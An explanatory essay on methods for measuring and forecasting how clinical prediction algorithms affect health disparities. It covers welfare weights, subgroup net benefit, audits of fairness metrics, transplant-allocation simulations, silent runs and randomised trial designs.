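To set the weights, Kasy and Abebe suggest measuring welfare as the average of $Y^\gamma$, where $Y$ is a person's outcome and a $\gamma$ below 1 expresses aversion to inequality. This can't work with a yes-or-no outcome, because 0 and 1 stay the same when raised to any positive power, so an evaluator would need a graded measure of health.

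### How do health economists trade total health against equality?

*Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis* usually measures health as quality-adjusted life expectancy, which counts a year in poor health as less than a full year. Ordinary cost-effectiveness analysis compares the total health a programme adds with the health the same money could have produced elsewhere. The distributional version estimates who gains and who loses.

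*Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Among at Risk Populations* is a protocol for this kind of analysis, applied to screening for an eye disease that diabetes can cause. Suppose a health service can send standard invitations or pay for outreach in poorer areas. The table uses invented numbers to show the healthy years each option adds per person, after subtracting the health lost elsewhere because of its cost.

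| | Worse-off group | Better-off group | Gap in healthy life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 62 years | 72 years | 10 years |
| Standard invitations | +0.10 | +0.30 | 10.20 years |
| Outreach | +0.20 | +0.15 | 9.95 years |

With 1,000 people in each group, the standard invitations add 400 healthy years in total and outreach adds 350, a difference of 50. According to the protocol, this difference is useful to decision-makers in its own right, before anyone applies an index of inequality.

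Outreach gives the worse-off group an extra 0.10 years and costs the better-off group 0.15, so it is worth choosing if a year for someone in the worse-off group counts for more than 1.5 times as much. A common welfare function, named after the economist Anthony Atkinson, gives a person with lifetime health $h$ a weight proportional to

$$h^{-\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the degree of aversion to inequality. (It equals $1-\gamma$ in Kasy and Abebe's notation.) If $\varepsilon$ is 0, only the total matters. If it is 1, a year for the worse-off group counts 72/62, or 1.16 times, as much. Outreach becomes the better choice when $\varepsilon$ is above about 2.7. A health service can publish that number, and people who disagree with the decision can see how averse to inequality they would have to be to change it.

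The analyst still has to choose between absolute and relative inequality. *When the technical is also normative* gives an example in which everyone's health improves by 5%, so 62 and 72 years become 65.1 and 75.6. A relative index would show no change in inequality, while the absolute gap would grow by half a year. The screening protocol's team plans to consult a senior health economist when choosing the measure, which leaves a value judgement largely to specialists.

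### Can we compare what a model does for each group?

Many evaluations of prediction models already weigh benefits against burdens. *Net benefit* is the number of true positives per person minus the number of false positives, weighted by the odds of the threshold $t$:

$$NB = \frac{TP}{N} - \frac{t}{1-t}\,\frac{FP}{N}$$

At a threshold of 10%, the odds are 1 to 9, so nine unnecessary treatments cancel out one useful one.

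In the earlier drug example, doctors knew everyone's exact risk and treated people whose risk was above 10%. Per 100 people in group A, they treated 10 who would have fallen ill and 40 who wouldn't, for a net benefit of 5.6. In group B, they treated 6 who would have fallen ill and 44 who wouldn't, for a net benefit of 1.1, so the model helped group A five times as much as group B.

That is no reason to change it, because B's net benefit is already as high as the available information allows, and equalising the two figures would require treating A worse. Net benefit also leaves out how ill each group was to begin with. Treating nobody, for example, gives both groups a net benefit of zero, even though 12.5% of A and 8.5% of B would fall ill.

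Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, had already brought net benefit into the study of fairness in healthcare. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues adapted it for comparing groups by putting the missing starting point back:

$$sNB = 1 - \pi + \lambda\,NB$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of the group who would have the outcome without treatment, and $\lambda$ is the treatment's effectiveness, from 0 (useless) to 1 (a complete cure). If the drug prevents half the illness, this *subgroup net benefit* rises from 87.5 to 90.3 per 100 in A and from 91.5 to 92.1 in B. The gap falls from 4 points to 1.8 because A, which has more illness, benefits more.

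The researchers tried this on records of 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Their model predicted each person's risk of developing type 2 diabetes within five years, so that doctors could refer people with a risk above 15% to a programme on diet and exercise. They took the value $\lambda = 0.58$ from a trial of such a programme. The table gives the subgroup net benefit per 10,000 people.

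| | Nobody referred | Model that uses ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 |
| Other ethnicity | 9,679 | 9,690 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 |
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 |

Every group gained, and the gap between white and Asian people narrowed by 48 (95% interval 32 to 66), about a ninth of its original size. A model that omitted ethnicity underestimated Asian people's risk and more than halved their gain. Referring a random 5% of people also narrowed the gap, but it harmed both groups through unnecessary referrals. It harmed white people more because fewer of them would have developed diabetes.

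These forecasts of benefit are based on old records and assume that everyone the model flags takes part. If all flagged white people took part but only 40% of flagged Asian people did, the gap would narrow by about 15 instead of 48. The calculation also treats diagnoses as correct, so any label bias would affect the forecasts.

The team's second example, lung cancer screening, shows how much overall benefit might be lost by giving priority to the worst off. Without a limit on scans, the model helped people at every level of deprivation. When the researchers allowed scans for only 3% of people, they had to choose between the greatest overall benefit and the greatest benefit to the most deprived fifth. Across the best available policies, the overall benefit varied by only 0.8 per 10,000, while the benefit to the most deprived fifth varied by 4.2. On these numbers, a health service could noticeably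 increase the benefit to the most deprived fifth while giving up very little overall.

Adding up net benefit across groups can be misleading if the treatment helps some people more than others. *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two equal groups in which half the people are ill. Treating an ill person adds 60 points of quality of life in one group and 45 in the other. A model misses 10% of the ill people in the first group and 2% in the second, but spares most healthy people an unnecessary treatment. The model has a higher overall net benefit than treating everyone, 0.469 against 0.467, yet treating everyone produces slightly more quality of life. This happens because net benefit counts each true positive equally, while the model misses more ill people in the group that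 gains more from treatment. Subgroup net benefit has a similar problem if being ill and untreated is worse in one group than in the other.

### Kasy and Abebe's three objections

Comparing outcomes also reveals problems that fairness metrics can't detect, however carefully an auditor computes them. Kasy and Abebe object that the leading metrics

- accept any inequality that follows from the decision-maker's own goal,
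- look only at treatment inside the algorithm, and
- ignore inequality within groups.

If the goal is profit, for example, "merit" means whatever contributes to profit. The metrics don't account for where differences in merit came from. In healthcare, this objection is strongest when the goal differs from the patient's interest, as with the care programme that ranked people by cost, and weaker when a hospital ranks patients by how much a treatment would help them.

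Their example of *narrow bracketing*, their term for looking only inside the algorithm, involves an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. Each group has suitable and unsuitable members, and the four kinds of people are equally common. Members of the advantaged group start with an outcome of 1 and members of the disadvantaged group with 0. Being hired adds 1. The employer hires every suitable person and, while a subsidy lasts, everyone in the disadvantaged group.

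| | Start | Final outcome with the subsidy | Final outcome without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged, suitable | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Advantaged, unsuitable | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Disadvantaged, suitable | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Disadvantaged, unsuitable | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Variance of outcomes | | 3/16 | 1/2 |

With the subsidy, all the advantaged people the employer hires are suitable, but only half of the disadvantaged people it hires are, so the policy fails predictive parity. Ending the subsidy achieves predictive parity but raises the variance from 3/16 to 1/2 and widens the gap between the groups' averages from 0.5 to 1.

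Part of the change comes from hiring fewer people. But the point still holds if there are only two jobs for every four people. If both go to the disadvantaged group, everybody ends up with 1, the same average as without the subsidy but with no inequality. The example assumes that an unsuitable person gains as much from the job as a suitable one. An unnecessary operation doesn't help a patient in that way, so the example applies better to things most people would welcome, such as a nurse's time or a lift to the clinic.

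Another of their examples shows inequality growing within a group. An employer hires everyone with a merit of at least 1. The average merit of the people it hires is 2 in one group and 1.5 in the other. When a reform requires these averages to match, the employer stops hiring the less qualified half of the second group. Their outcomes fall from 2 to 1, while those of the other half stay at 3. Nobody gains, and the variance across the whole population rises from about 1.2 to 1.6.

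Kasy and Abebe also tested their argument on the COMPAS data about American defendants. They estimated that the gap in average jail time between Black and white defendants was about 23 days with the actual scores. Lowering Black defendants' scores by one point and raising white defendants' by one would cut the gap to 12 days but worsen predictive parity. Perfect prediction would satisfy predictive parity and leave the gap at 23 days. These estimates rest on the strong assumption that the recorded characteristics capture everything that affects both a defendant's score and jail time.

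### Does equal treatment matter in itself?

A defender of fairness metrics could reply that inequality caused by discrimination may be less legitimate than inequality from other causes, and so more important to remove. On this view, a hospital wrongs a patient if it passes her over because of her race, even if its policy narrows the overall gap. Kasy (2024) describes this argument in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality* but argues against it, preferring to judge decisions by their effects on welfare and to study discrimination as one cause of unequal welfare.

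Chohlas-Wood and colleagues describe the disagreement in terms of ethical theory. Someone may value a fairness rule for its own sake or for its results. They think both positions are defensible, but that people who hold the first should acknowledge the worse results it can produce. For instance, a diabetes model that ignores race would leave nearly 14% of Asian patients without a blood test they could expect to benefit from. Someone might accept this because they think it wrong to treat patients differently by race, or because they fear that doing so encourages false beliefs about biology.

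Two of those researchers, Madison Coots and Sharad Goel, later argued for the second position in a review of health algorithms. They and their colleagues favor *consequentialism*, which judges an algorithm by its effects on people and society. They compared diabetes models with and without race by giving each correct diagnosis a fixed benefit and each test a fixed cost. The model with race was much better calibrated, but its total benefit was only 0.2% higher. Both models gave 94% of people the same advice, and most of the others were close to the threshold for testing, where a test makes little difference. The researchers say that their benefit function is only illustrative and that agreeing on a proper one is hard.

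Kasy and Goel both judge algorithms by their consequences but can still disagree about a particular one. Unlike a calculation that values a correct diagnosis equally for everyone, the kind of welfare function Kasy favours has a built-in preference for helping people who are worse off.

The public is divided too. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues asked 144 Americans how to share out free rides to court in an imaginary city with equal numbers of Black and white residents. Black residents lived farther from court, so their rides cost more.

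| Share of rides for Black residents | Black people who avoid jail | White people who avoid jail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70 | 610 | 680 |
| 30% | 220 | 510 | 730 |
| 50% | 355 | 355 | 710 |
| 70% | 430 | 190 | 620 |
| 90% | 470 | 50 | 520 |

Only 19% chose the option that kept the most people out of jail. The most popular choice was an equal split. Compared with the 30% option, an equal split helps 135 more Black people and 155 fewer white people, so someone who cared only about outcomes would have to give each Black person at least 1.15 times the weight of each white person to prefer it. But respondents may have chosen an equal split because they value equal treatment in itself. The survey can't separate these motives, and preferences about court may not carry over to medical care.

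### Which groups, and which people?

A gap also depends on how an evaluator divides people up. Suppose the admission rate is 20 per 100 for Black women and white men, and 10 per 100 for Black men and white women. If the four groups are the same size, the rate is 15 per 100 for Black people, white people, women and men, so comparing by race alone or by sex alone would show no gap.

Checking every combination of characteristics soon leaves too little data for each group. UK Biobank's diabetes sample had about 7,600 Black participants. Dividing them by sex and five levels of deprivation would leave an average of about 760 people per group, of whom around 33 would develop diabetes in five years. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues recommend concentrating on groups with a known history of worse health, including combined groups. Evaluators can name these in advance, which also makes it less tempting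 to search for a division that gives a convenient answer.

With more than two groups, someone must decide whether a small group counts as much as a large one. WHO illustrates this with childhood vaccination in Ethiopia in 2000, when coverage was 81% in the capital but 21% or less in the three largest regions, which together had 89% of the population. Weighting regions by population showed more inequality than counting them equally, because many small regions had higher coverage than the large ones. Counting groups equally keeps a small group, such as people who are homeless, from disappearing into the average, but it misses changes in a group's size, such as a doubling of homelessness.

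A group's average health can also change because people join or leave the group. If the healthiest people in the countryside move to the city, average rural health gets worse even if nobody becomes ill.

Finally, the evaluator has to decide whether to count everyone or only the people the algorithm scored. Kasy and Abebe note that the population of interest is often much larger than the group an algorithm covers. Suppose a clinic's model scores everyone in group A but only half of group B, because the other half aren't registered with a doctor. The programme prevents 4 admissions per 100 people scored in A and 6 per 100 in B. B benefits more among registered patients, but across the whole population the programme prevents only 3 admissions per 100 people in B. If B started with a higher admission rate, the gap between the groups has widened by one admission per 100 people.

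## How can the effect on disparities be forecast before deployment?

To forecast an algorithm's effect on a disparity, an analyst estimates how people's outcomes would change if a health system began using it. Researchers who study *path-specific causal fairness* instead investigate how a patient's race or sex influenced a prediction or a past outcome. The two questions are easy to confuse because both are causal questions about groups and algorithms.

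Path-specific methods divide a difference between groups into parts. *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (Plečko, 2026) does this for racial differences in survival after admission to intensive care. One part is the direct effect of race on survival, and another is the effect of race through the patient's diagnosis and severity of illness. The rest reflects factors such as age, which may vary with race although race doesn't cause them.

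Kashyap, Matijevic and colleagues (2026), in *A pipeline for enabling path-specific causal fairness in observational health data*, compared these parts in medical records with the same parts in models trained on those records. In one example, among patients who already had heart disease, the direct effect of being male on the chance of a heart attack diagnosis was 0.3 percentage points in the records, with an interval that included zero. In the model, being male directly raised the chance of being flagged by 7.3 points. Some of that increase may reflect scale, because a model tuned to balance sensitivity and specificity can flag many more people than have the condition.

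One correction removed the direct effect of sex and lowered the model's AUC only from 0.812 to 0.809. The analysis can help a developer who wants to know whether a model treats women differently. But it doesn't include what a cardiologist would do when the model flags a patient, so a hospital can't use it to predict whether fewer women would die.

### Kasy and Abebe's audit

Kasy and Abebe describe a way to estimate how changing an algorithm would affect inequality, using data from before the change. Suppose a health system uses a score to choose patients for a care programme and is considering a new score. Groups A and B are the same size, and people in B have more hospital admissions.

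The auditor first chooses an outcome, a measure of inequality and a population. Here the outcome is admissions per person per year, the measure is B's average minus A's, and the population is everyone the system scores. An auditor who doesn't want to choose one measure can report the effect on every percentile of the outcome, which Kasy and Abebe consider a good default.

The next step is to calculate the *influence function*, which gives each person a number. The number shows how much the measure would change if the population contained slightly more people with the same outcome and record. For the difference between two groups' averages, Kasy and Abebe use

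$$IF = Y\left(\frac{B}{p} - \frac{1-B}{1-p}\right) - \nu$$

where $Y$ is the person's number of admissions, $B$ is 1 for people in group B and 0 for people in group A, $p$ is group B's share of the population, and $\nu$ is the current gap. With groups of equal size, the bracket is 2 for people in B and −2 for people in A. To see why, imagine preventing one admission in B in a population of 2,000. The overall average falls by 1/2,000, but B's average, and therefore the gap, falls by 1/1,000. Preventing an admission in A widens the gap by the same amount.

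The auditor then estimates how a place in the programme changes this number for people with a given record $x$:

$$n(x) = E[\,IF(Y^1,x) - IF(Y^0,x) \mid X=x\,]$$

$Y^1$ and $Y^0$ are a person's outcomes with and without the programme. Kasy and Abebe estimated effects with a *causal forest*, which averages many decision trees that sort people by how much the treatment seems to affect them. If each place on the programme prevents 0.30 admissions a year, $n(x)$ is −0.60 in group B and +0.60 in group A.

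The auditor also needs to know how the new score would change each person's chance of a place, $\Delta w(x) = w(x) - w^*(x)$, where $w^*$ is the chance under the old score and $w$ the chance under the new one. Finally, the auditor multiplies the two quantities for each person and takes the average:

$$\widehat{\Delta\nu} = \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Delta w(x_i)\,n(x_i)$$

The result, $\widehat{\Delta\nu}$, is the estimated change in the gap. $N$ is the number of people in the sample, $x_i$ is person $i$'s record, and $\alpha$ is the share of the population of interest that the algorithm covers.

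Suppose the new score raises enrolment by 8 percentage points in group B and lowers it by 4 in group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the chance of a place, $\Delta w$ | −0.04 | +0.08 |
| Effect of a place on admissions | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Effect of a place on the influence function, $n(x)$ | +0.60 | −0.60 |
| Product | −0.024 | −0.048 |

The average of the two products is −0.036, so the gap narrows by 0.036 admissions per person. As a check, admissions fall by 0.08 × 0.30 = 0.024 per person in B and rise by 0.04 × 0.30 = 0.012 in A, which also narrows the gap by 0.036. If the algorithm covered only half the population of interest, with the same mix of groups, $\alpha$ would be 0.5 and the gap would narrow by 0.018.

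If a place prevents only 0.10 admissions in group B, perhaps because people there can't get to the sessions, the gap still narrows by 0.020. But 0.012 of that comes from admissions rising in group A as people there lose their places. Total admissions rise by 2 per 1,000 people, instead of falling by 6 per 1,000 as in the original example. An auditor should therefore calculate the effect on the average outcome as well as on the gap.

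The formula is exact for a difference between group averages, as long as the groups' sizes don't change. For measures such as the variance or a ratio, it is an approximation that works best for small changes.

### The COMPAS illustration

Kasy and Abebe used a causal forest to produce their COMPAS estimates. The table gives the figures behind the jail-time gaps for three sets of scores: those adjusted by one point for race, the actual scores, and perfect prediction. For perfect prediction, they gave the highest score to everyone who reoffended within two years and the lowest to everyone else.

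| | Race-adjusted scores | Actual scores | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-scoring Black defendants who reoffended | 67% | 64% | 100% |
| High-scoring white defendants who reoffended | 55% | 60% | 100% |
| Average jail time, Black defendants | 49.1 days | 53.0 days | 65.9 days |
| Average jail time, white defendants | 36.9 days | 29.5 days | 42.9 days |
| Gap in jail time | 12.2 days | 23.5 days | 23.0 days |

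Replacing the race-adjusted scores with the actual ones improves predictive parity by shrinking the difference in reoffending among high scorers from 12 points to 4, but it nearly doubles the gap in jail time. Perfect prediction would raise average jail time for all defendants from 44 days to 57.

The comparison makes the strong assumption that the recorded characteristics are complete enough. It also assumes that judges would respond to adjusted scores as they do to the actual ones, but a judge who knew about the adjustment might mentally reverse it.

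### What is prospective fairness?

Zezulka and Genin (2023) argue in *Performativity and Prospective Fairness* that analysts should compare inequality before an algorithm is in use with the inequality likely to follow, an approach they call *prospective fairness*. Their example is job training for people who have recently lost their jobs. Some employment services predict who will stay unemployed for a long time, but they use the predictions differently. In Flanders, staff contact the people at highest risk first. The Austrian service planned to concentrate support on people with middling prospects, because it assumed that training does little for people whose prospects are very good or very bad.

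In Zezulka and Genin's simple model, training cuts a person's chance of long-term unemployment by 20 percentage points, and caring for relatives raises it by 30. Sixty per cent of women have caring duties, compared with 20% of everyone else. The employment service has training places for about 40% of people.

| Who gets training | Long-term unemployed women | Long-term unemployed among everyone else | Gap |
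|---|---|---|---|
| People chosen at random | 56% | 44% | 12 points |
| People at highest risk | 52% | 48% | 4 points |
| People at middling risk | 58% | 41% | 17 points |

Both risk-based policies use the same predictions, so every model-level fairness metric is the same for both, but one policy cuts the gap by two-thirds and the other widens it.

Some fairness criteria also stop holding once people act on the predictions. Suppose 20% of patients with a score of 20% return to hospital in both groups. A nurse then starts phoning them, and the calls work better in group A. Now 12% of these patients return in A and 16% in B, so the same score no longer means the same risk. Zezulka and Genin cite a proof by Alan Mishler and Niccolò Dalmasso that this problem affects both equalised odds and the requirement that a score mean the same risk in every group.

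To forecast outcomes, Zezulka and Genin use the formula

$$P_{\text{post}}(Y=y \mid A=a) = \sum_{x,d} P_{\text{pre}}(Y=y \mid A=a, X=x, D=d)\;P_{\text{pre}}(X=x \mid A=a)\;P_{\text{post}}(D=d \mid A=a, X=x)$$

Here $Y$ is the outcome, $A$ the group, $X$ the record and $D$ the decision, such as which programme a person enters. "Pre" and "post" mean before and after deployment, and the sum covers every combination of record and decision that the new policy allows. Past data show how people with each record fared under each decision, and how common each record is in the group. The analyst still has to work out how often people with each record would get each decision under the new policy.

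The formula is correct if five conditions hold. The right-hand column shows how a hospital might break them.

| Condition | What it requires | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | People's recorded outcomes are the ones their treatment produces | "A call" meant ten minutes with a nurse in the old data and means a recorded message now |
| Unconfoundedness | Among people with the same record and group, treatment is unrelated to how they would fare with or without it | Nurses ring the patients who sound breathless, and nobody records it |
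| No unprecedented decisions | Everyone who might get a treatment under the new policy had some chance of it under the old one | The new score picks patients the programme never accepted |
| Stable effects | The treatment works as well as before for people with the same record | The programme doubles in size and each nurse has less time |
| No feedback | The mix of people arriving stays the same | This year's calls change which patients come to hospital next year |

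### The forecast for Swiss job seekers

In *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods*, Zezulka and Genin (2024) applied this approach to data on 64,296 people who registered as unemployed in German-speaking Switzerland in 2003. They used half of the data to train the risk models and the other half for the forecasts.

The researchers estimated how well each of six programmes would work for each person. Vocational and computer courses cut the risk of long-term unemployment by about 11 percentage points on average, but job search and employment programmes raised it by two to three points. They then ranked people by predicted risk and gave each person the most effective programme that still had room. They repeated this with risk scores constrained to have similar sensitivity for men and women.

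| | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual long-term unemployment | 43.6% | 39.7% | 3.9 points |
| Unconstrained scores | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 points |
| Scores constrained for similar sensitivity | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 points |
| Unconstrained scores, five times the places | 35.1% | 34.2% | 0.9 points |
| Constrained scores, five times the places | 36.2% | 33.2% | 3.0 points |

The constraint widened the gap because women really did have a higher risk. It pushed women's scores towards men's, which gave men more of the places on effective courses.

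Zezulka and Genin conclude that fairness constraints undermine efforts to reduce both the gap and overall unemployment. The figures for similar sensitivity support the conclusion about the gap, but overall long-term unemployment works out at about 38.6% with or without the constraint. Concentrating on people at medium risk, as Austria planned to do, also produced an overall rate of 38.6%, with a slightly larger gap of 3.4 points. The forecast therefore does not support the argument that leaving out the people at highest risk is more efficient.

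Matching people to programmes had a larger effect. Giving people the programme with the best estimated effect, instead of a random one, reduced overall long-term unemployment by about 1.5 points. That figure is probably too optimistic, because the researchers used the same estimates to choose each programme and to predict its result, and a programme may look best for someone partly by chance. They also didn't account for uncertainty in the individual effects, so it is hard to know how seriously to take a difference of less than one point between two gaps.

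*On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) points out that most studies of this kind treat the number of places as fixed. In the Swiss forecast, having five times as many places narrowed the gap more than removing the constraint did. A hospital considering a new score could likewise forecast what it would gain from hiring another nurse.

### Do the conditions hold in health data?

Unmeasured confounding is a serious problem in medicine because clinicians act on things they see but don't record. Suppose half of the patients with the same record sound breathless when they leave hospital. Without a call, 40% of the breathless patients and 20% of the others would return. Nurses call only the breathless patients, and the calls prevent a quarter of their returns. In the data, 30% of the patients who got a call returned, compared with 20% of those who didn't. An analyst who doesn't know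 about the breathlessness would conclude that a call raises the risk of return by 10 points, when it lowered the risk for the patients called by 10 points.

Past treatment can also hide how much patients need it. *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (Mesinovic, Buhlan and Zhu, 2025) describes a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had treated them more aggressively.

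If confounding differs between groups, it distorts the forecast gap. For instance, nurses might call breathless patients in group B but choose whom to call at random in group A. The forecast would show calls helping A and harming B. Access to care is another likely confounder. Kashyap and colleagues use yearly visits as a stand-in for access to care and trust in it, but they describe this measure as noisy.

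An auditor can't tell from the records how much confounding remains, but can work out how much would change the decision. In the care programme example, suppose each place in group A really does prevent 0.30 admissions. Total admissions then fall only if each place in B prevents more than 0.15. The gap narrows even if the programme does nothing for B, since people in A lose places. If the estimate for B is 0.30 and only implausibly strong confounding would halve it, the health system can be fairly confident that total admissions will fall.

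Some kinds of patients may never have had the treatment. The hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied asked doctors to consider only patients above the 55th percentile of predicted cost. A score based on illness might choose patients below that level, few or none of whom would have been in the programme before. Statistical software will usually still give an estimate for them, by extrapolating from patients with higher predicted costs. Suppose these patients account for 2 of the 8 points by which enrolment rises in group B. The gap then narrows by 0.030 if the programme does nothing for them, and by 0.042 if it helps them twice as much as other patients.

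When a system has tried several options on similar people, its logs can be used to forecast how each option would affect different groups. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) reports on an AI health coach that sometimes used software tools. The researchers reweighted past conversations to estimate how users would fare under other policies. Heavy tool use had the best estimated average result, but it was worse for people with low health literacy and high confidence in managing their health. The sample was small and not very diverse, so the study supports forecasting results by group more than it supports any particular coach design.

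The forecast also depends on how many places are available. With groups of equal size, the new score in the care programme example requires two more places for every 100 people. If the health system can't provide them, a 4-point fall in the share of group A with places allows only a 4-point rise in group B, and the gap narrows by 0.024 instead of 0.036. If it does provide them, the programme may become less effective as nurses take on more patients.

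The forecast also depends on whether clinicians follow the score. Suppose doctors stop enrolling the patients in A whom the new score ranks lower, but accept only a quarter of the extra patients it recommends in B. The gap then narrows by 0.018, half the original forecast, and total admissions rise. Zezulka and Genin consider two extremes of discretion, one in which caseworkers always choose the best available programme and one in which they choose at random. Actual results could fall outside this range, because caseworkers could choose worse than randomly or ignore the priority list.

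### A simulated change to liver transplants

When patients compete for the same organs, each patient's chance of receiving one depends on everyone else's score. A simulation can account for this by allocating organs across the whole waiting list under each rule.

In the United States, a score called MELD helps determine who is offered a donated liver first. It uses laboratory tests to predict death within three months. An earlier version underestimated women's risk, partly because it relied on creatinine, a substance in the blood, as a measure of kidney function. At the same creatinine level, women tend to have worse kidney function than men. MELD 3.0, which took effect in July 2023, adds 1.33 points for women and limits the influence of very high creatinine.

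The simulator used for liver policy draws patients and donors from past records and offers each liver to patients in the order set by an allocation rule. It models whether patients get sicker, accept an organ or die. *Proposing a Sex-Adjusted Sodium-Adjusted MELD Score for Liver Transplant Allocation* tested an earlier proposal to help women by running the simulation ten times. Each run used the same simulated patients and organs for the proposed and existing scores, so any difference in the results came from the scores.

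For MELD 3.0, the simulation predicted 7,788 deaths on the waiting list instead of 7,850 (Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues, *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation*, 2026). Healio's *MELD 3.0 corrects disparity in access to liver transplant for women* (2022) described research, published before the change, in which the new score eliminated women's disadvantage in access.

The forecast about access seemed right at first, but the improvement faded. SRTR (2024), the US transplant registry, found that men's and women's transplant rates had equalised. *Sex and body size disparities under MELD 3.0* (Tanaka, Shane and Lai, 2025) found that women's odds of a transplant were 14% lower than men's before the change. Relative to men's, they rose by 36% when the new score took effect and were still up 18% after three months, but the gain had disappeared by September 2024. Adjusting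 for height removed the difference between women and men, which suggests that body size was an important part of the problem. MELD 3.0 adds the same number of points for every woman, whatever her height.

The evidence about deaths is harder to interpret. Di Napoli and colleagues conclude that MELD 3.0 failed to close the survival gap and that their findings contradict the simulation. Among people on the waiting list, six-month survival went from 92.9% to 92.3% for women and from 93.9% to 92.8% for men. On these figures the gap roughly halved, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out no change. Survival fell for both sexes, but this doesn't refute the simulation, which predicted the new score's effect if nothing else changed. The simulation also predicted a reduction in deaths of less than 1%, which would be hard to see in a simple before-and-after comparison.

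The simulator has known weaknesses. *Heterogeneous donor circles for fair liver transplant allocation* explains that the simulator uses data collected when organs were shared less widely to predict whether patients will accept a liver. *Creating synthetic populations in transplantation* adds that reusing past patients' data can make forecasts inaccurate when the population changes. Biases in who gets onto the waiting list also carry over into the simulation, which leaves out, for example, a woman whose doctor never refers her for a transplant.

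Newer simulators may help with some of this. Shin, Tunc and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*, built one with separate modules for the main decision rules, so researchers can update one module without rebuilding the rest. Its results closely match national data, which is a useful test, but a simulator that reproduces the past can still mispredict how surgeons will respond to a new rule.

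### What can a silent run add?

A hospital can also run a model on current patients without showing anyone the predictions. In 2024, Great Ormond Street Hospital in London did this for six months with a model that predicted how long children with heart conditions would stay. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that the silent run covered 1,052 admissions. Because clinicians couldn't see the predictions, the model couldn't influence the outcomes used to test it.

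A silent run shows whom the model would flag among the hospital's own patients, including those with missing data. By comparing the flags with the care patients received, an auditor can estimate how much each group's chance of treatment would change if clinicians followed the model. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends checking how well the model performs in each subgroup and how often it is used on patients unlike those it was built for. The hospital can then see how much its forecast depends on extrapolation.

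In the care programme example, a silent run could show that the new score would raise enrolment by 8 points in B and lower it by 4 in A, but not whether a place in the programme prevents 0.30 admissions or 0.10, or whether doctors would follow the score. For this reason, *AI as an intervention* recommends combining silent runs with estimates from past data before a hospital pays for a randomised trial.

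Hospitals have little guidance on using silent runs to forecast disparities. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on AI in use, found that silent runs vary widely in method and that no standard exists. Forecasting a disparity requires knowing how many people in each group the model would have moved onto or off the list, and a hospital that reports only overall accuracy from a silent run leaves this out.

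## How can the effect be measured once the algorithm is in use?

To measure how an algorithm in use has affected a disparity, an evaluator has to estimate how each group would have fared without it.

Let $Y(1)$ be a patient's outcome if her clinicians have access to the algorithm and $Y(0)$ her outcome if they don't. The effect of access in group $a$ is

$$\tau_a = E[\,Y(1) - Y(0) \mid A=a\,]$$

and the effect on the gap between groups A and B is $\tau_B - \tau_A$. Suppose access lowers returns to hospital from 30 to 26 per 100 patients in group B, and from 20 to 18 in group A. The effects are −4 and −2, so the gap narrows from 10 to 8. If the two effects were the other way round and the groups were the same size, the average effect would be the same, but the gap would widen to 12.

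The comparison is between having access to the algorithm's score and not having it, because a hospital can decide whether to show clinicians the score but can't make them use it. Researchers call the effect of access an *intention-to-treat* effect. It includes cases where doctors ignore the alert or patients don't answer the call.

A common mistake is to test the effect in each group separately instead of testing the difference between groups. If the effects are −4 in group B and −2 in group A, each with a margin of error of 3, only the effect in B is statistically significant. But the difference between the two effects is −2, with a margin of error of about 4, so the data don't show that the algorithm helped B more.

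### Randomised designs

In an individually randomised trial, such as Penn's trial of reminder calls, each patient is randomly assigned to care with or without the algorithm. Within each group, patients with and without access to the algorithm are alike on average, so any later difference between them is due to access or chance.

Such a trial can understate the effect if the same clinicians treat both sets of patients. After a few weeks, a nurse may notice that patients with several recent admissions tend to score high, and start phoning them even when she can't see their scores. The control patients then benefit from the algorithm too, which is called *contamination*, and the measured effect shrinks. If the nurses who mostly see group B learn this pattern faster, the measured effect shrinks more for B, and the evaluator will underestimate how much the algorithm narrows the gap.

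Evaluators can reduce contamination by randomising whole wards or clinics. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* cites a trial of this kind, called CONCERN, that tested an early warning system for hospital patients. In its preliminary results, deaths fell by 35.6% and time in hospital by 11.2%. (These are averages over all patients.)

Randomising clinics instead of individual patients makes the estimate less precise, because patients at the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes and each one adds less information. If each clinic has $m$ patients and $\rho$ is the correlation between their outcomes, the variance of the estimated overall effect is $1+(m-1)\rho$ times what it would be in an individually randomised trial. With 50 patients per clinic and a correlation of only 0.02, the variance nearly doubles. Segregation can also leave one arm of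 the trial with almost nobody from a particular group. Suppose an evaluator randomly gives the model to 10 of 20 clinics, and three of the 20 serve nearly everyone in group B. There is about a one-in-five chance that all three are assigned to the same arm. The evaluator can prevent this by randomising those three clinics separately from the rest.

A health system that wants the model everywhere can still randomise the order in which clinics start. In this *staggered rollout*, the evaluator compares clinics that have started with clinics that haven't, month by month. If the evaluator only compared months with the model to months without it, anything else that changed over the period would look like an effect of the model. A simple analysis assumes that the effect is constant, so the estimated average can be wrong if clinicians take three months to trust the scores or lose interest after six.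 If managers choose the order themselves, they may begin with well-staffed clinics that serve few people from group B.

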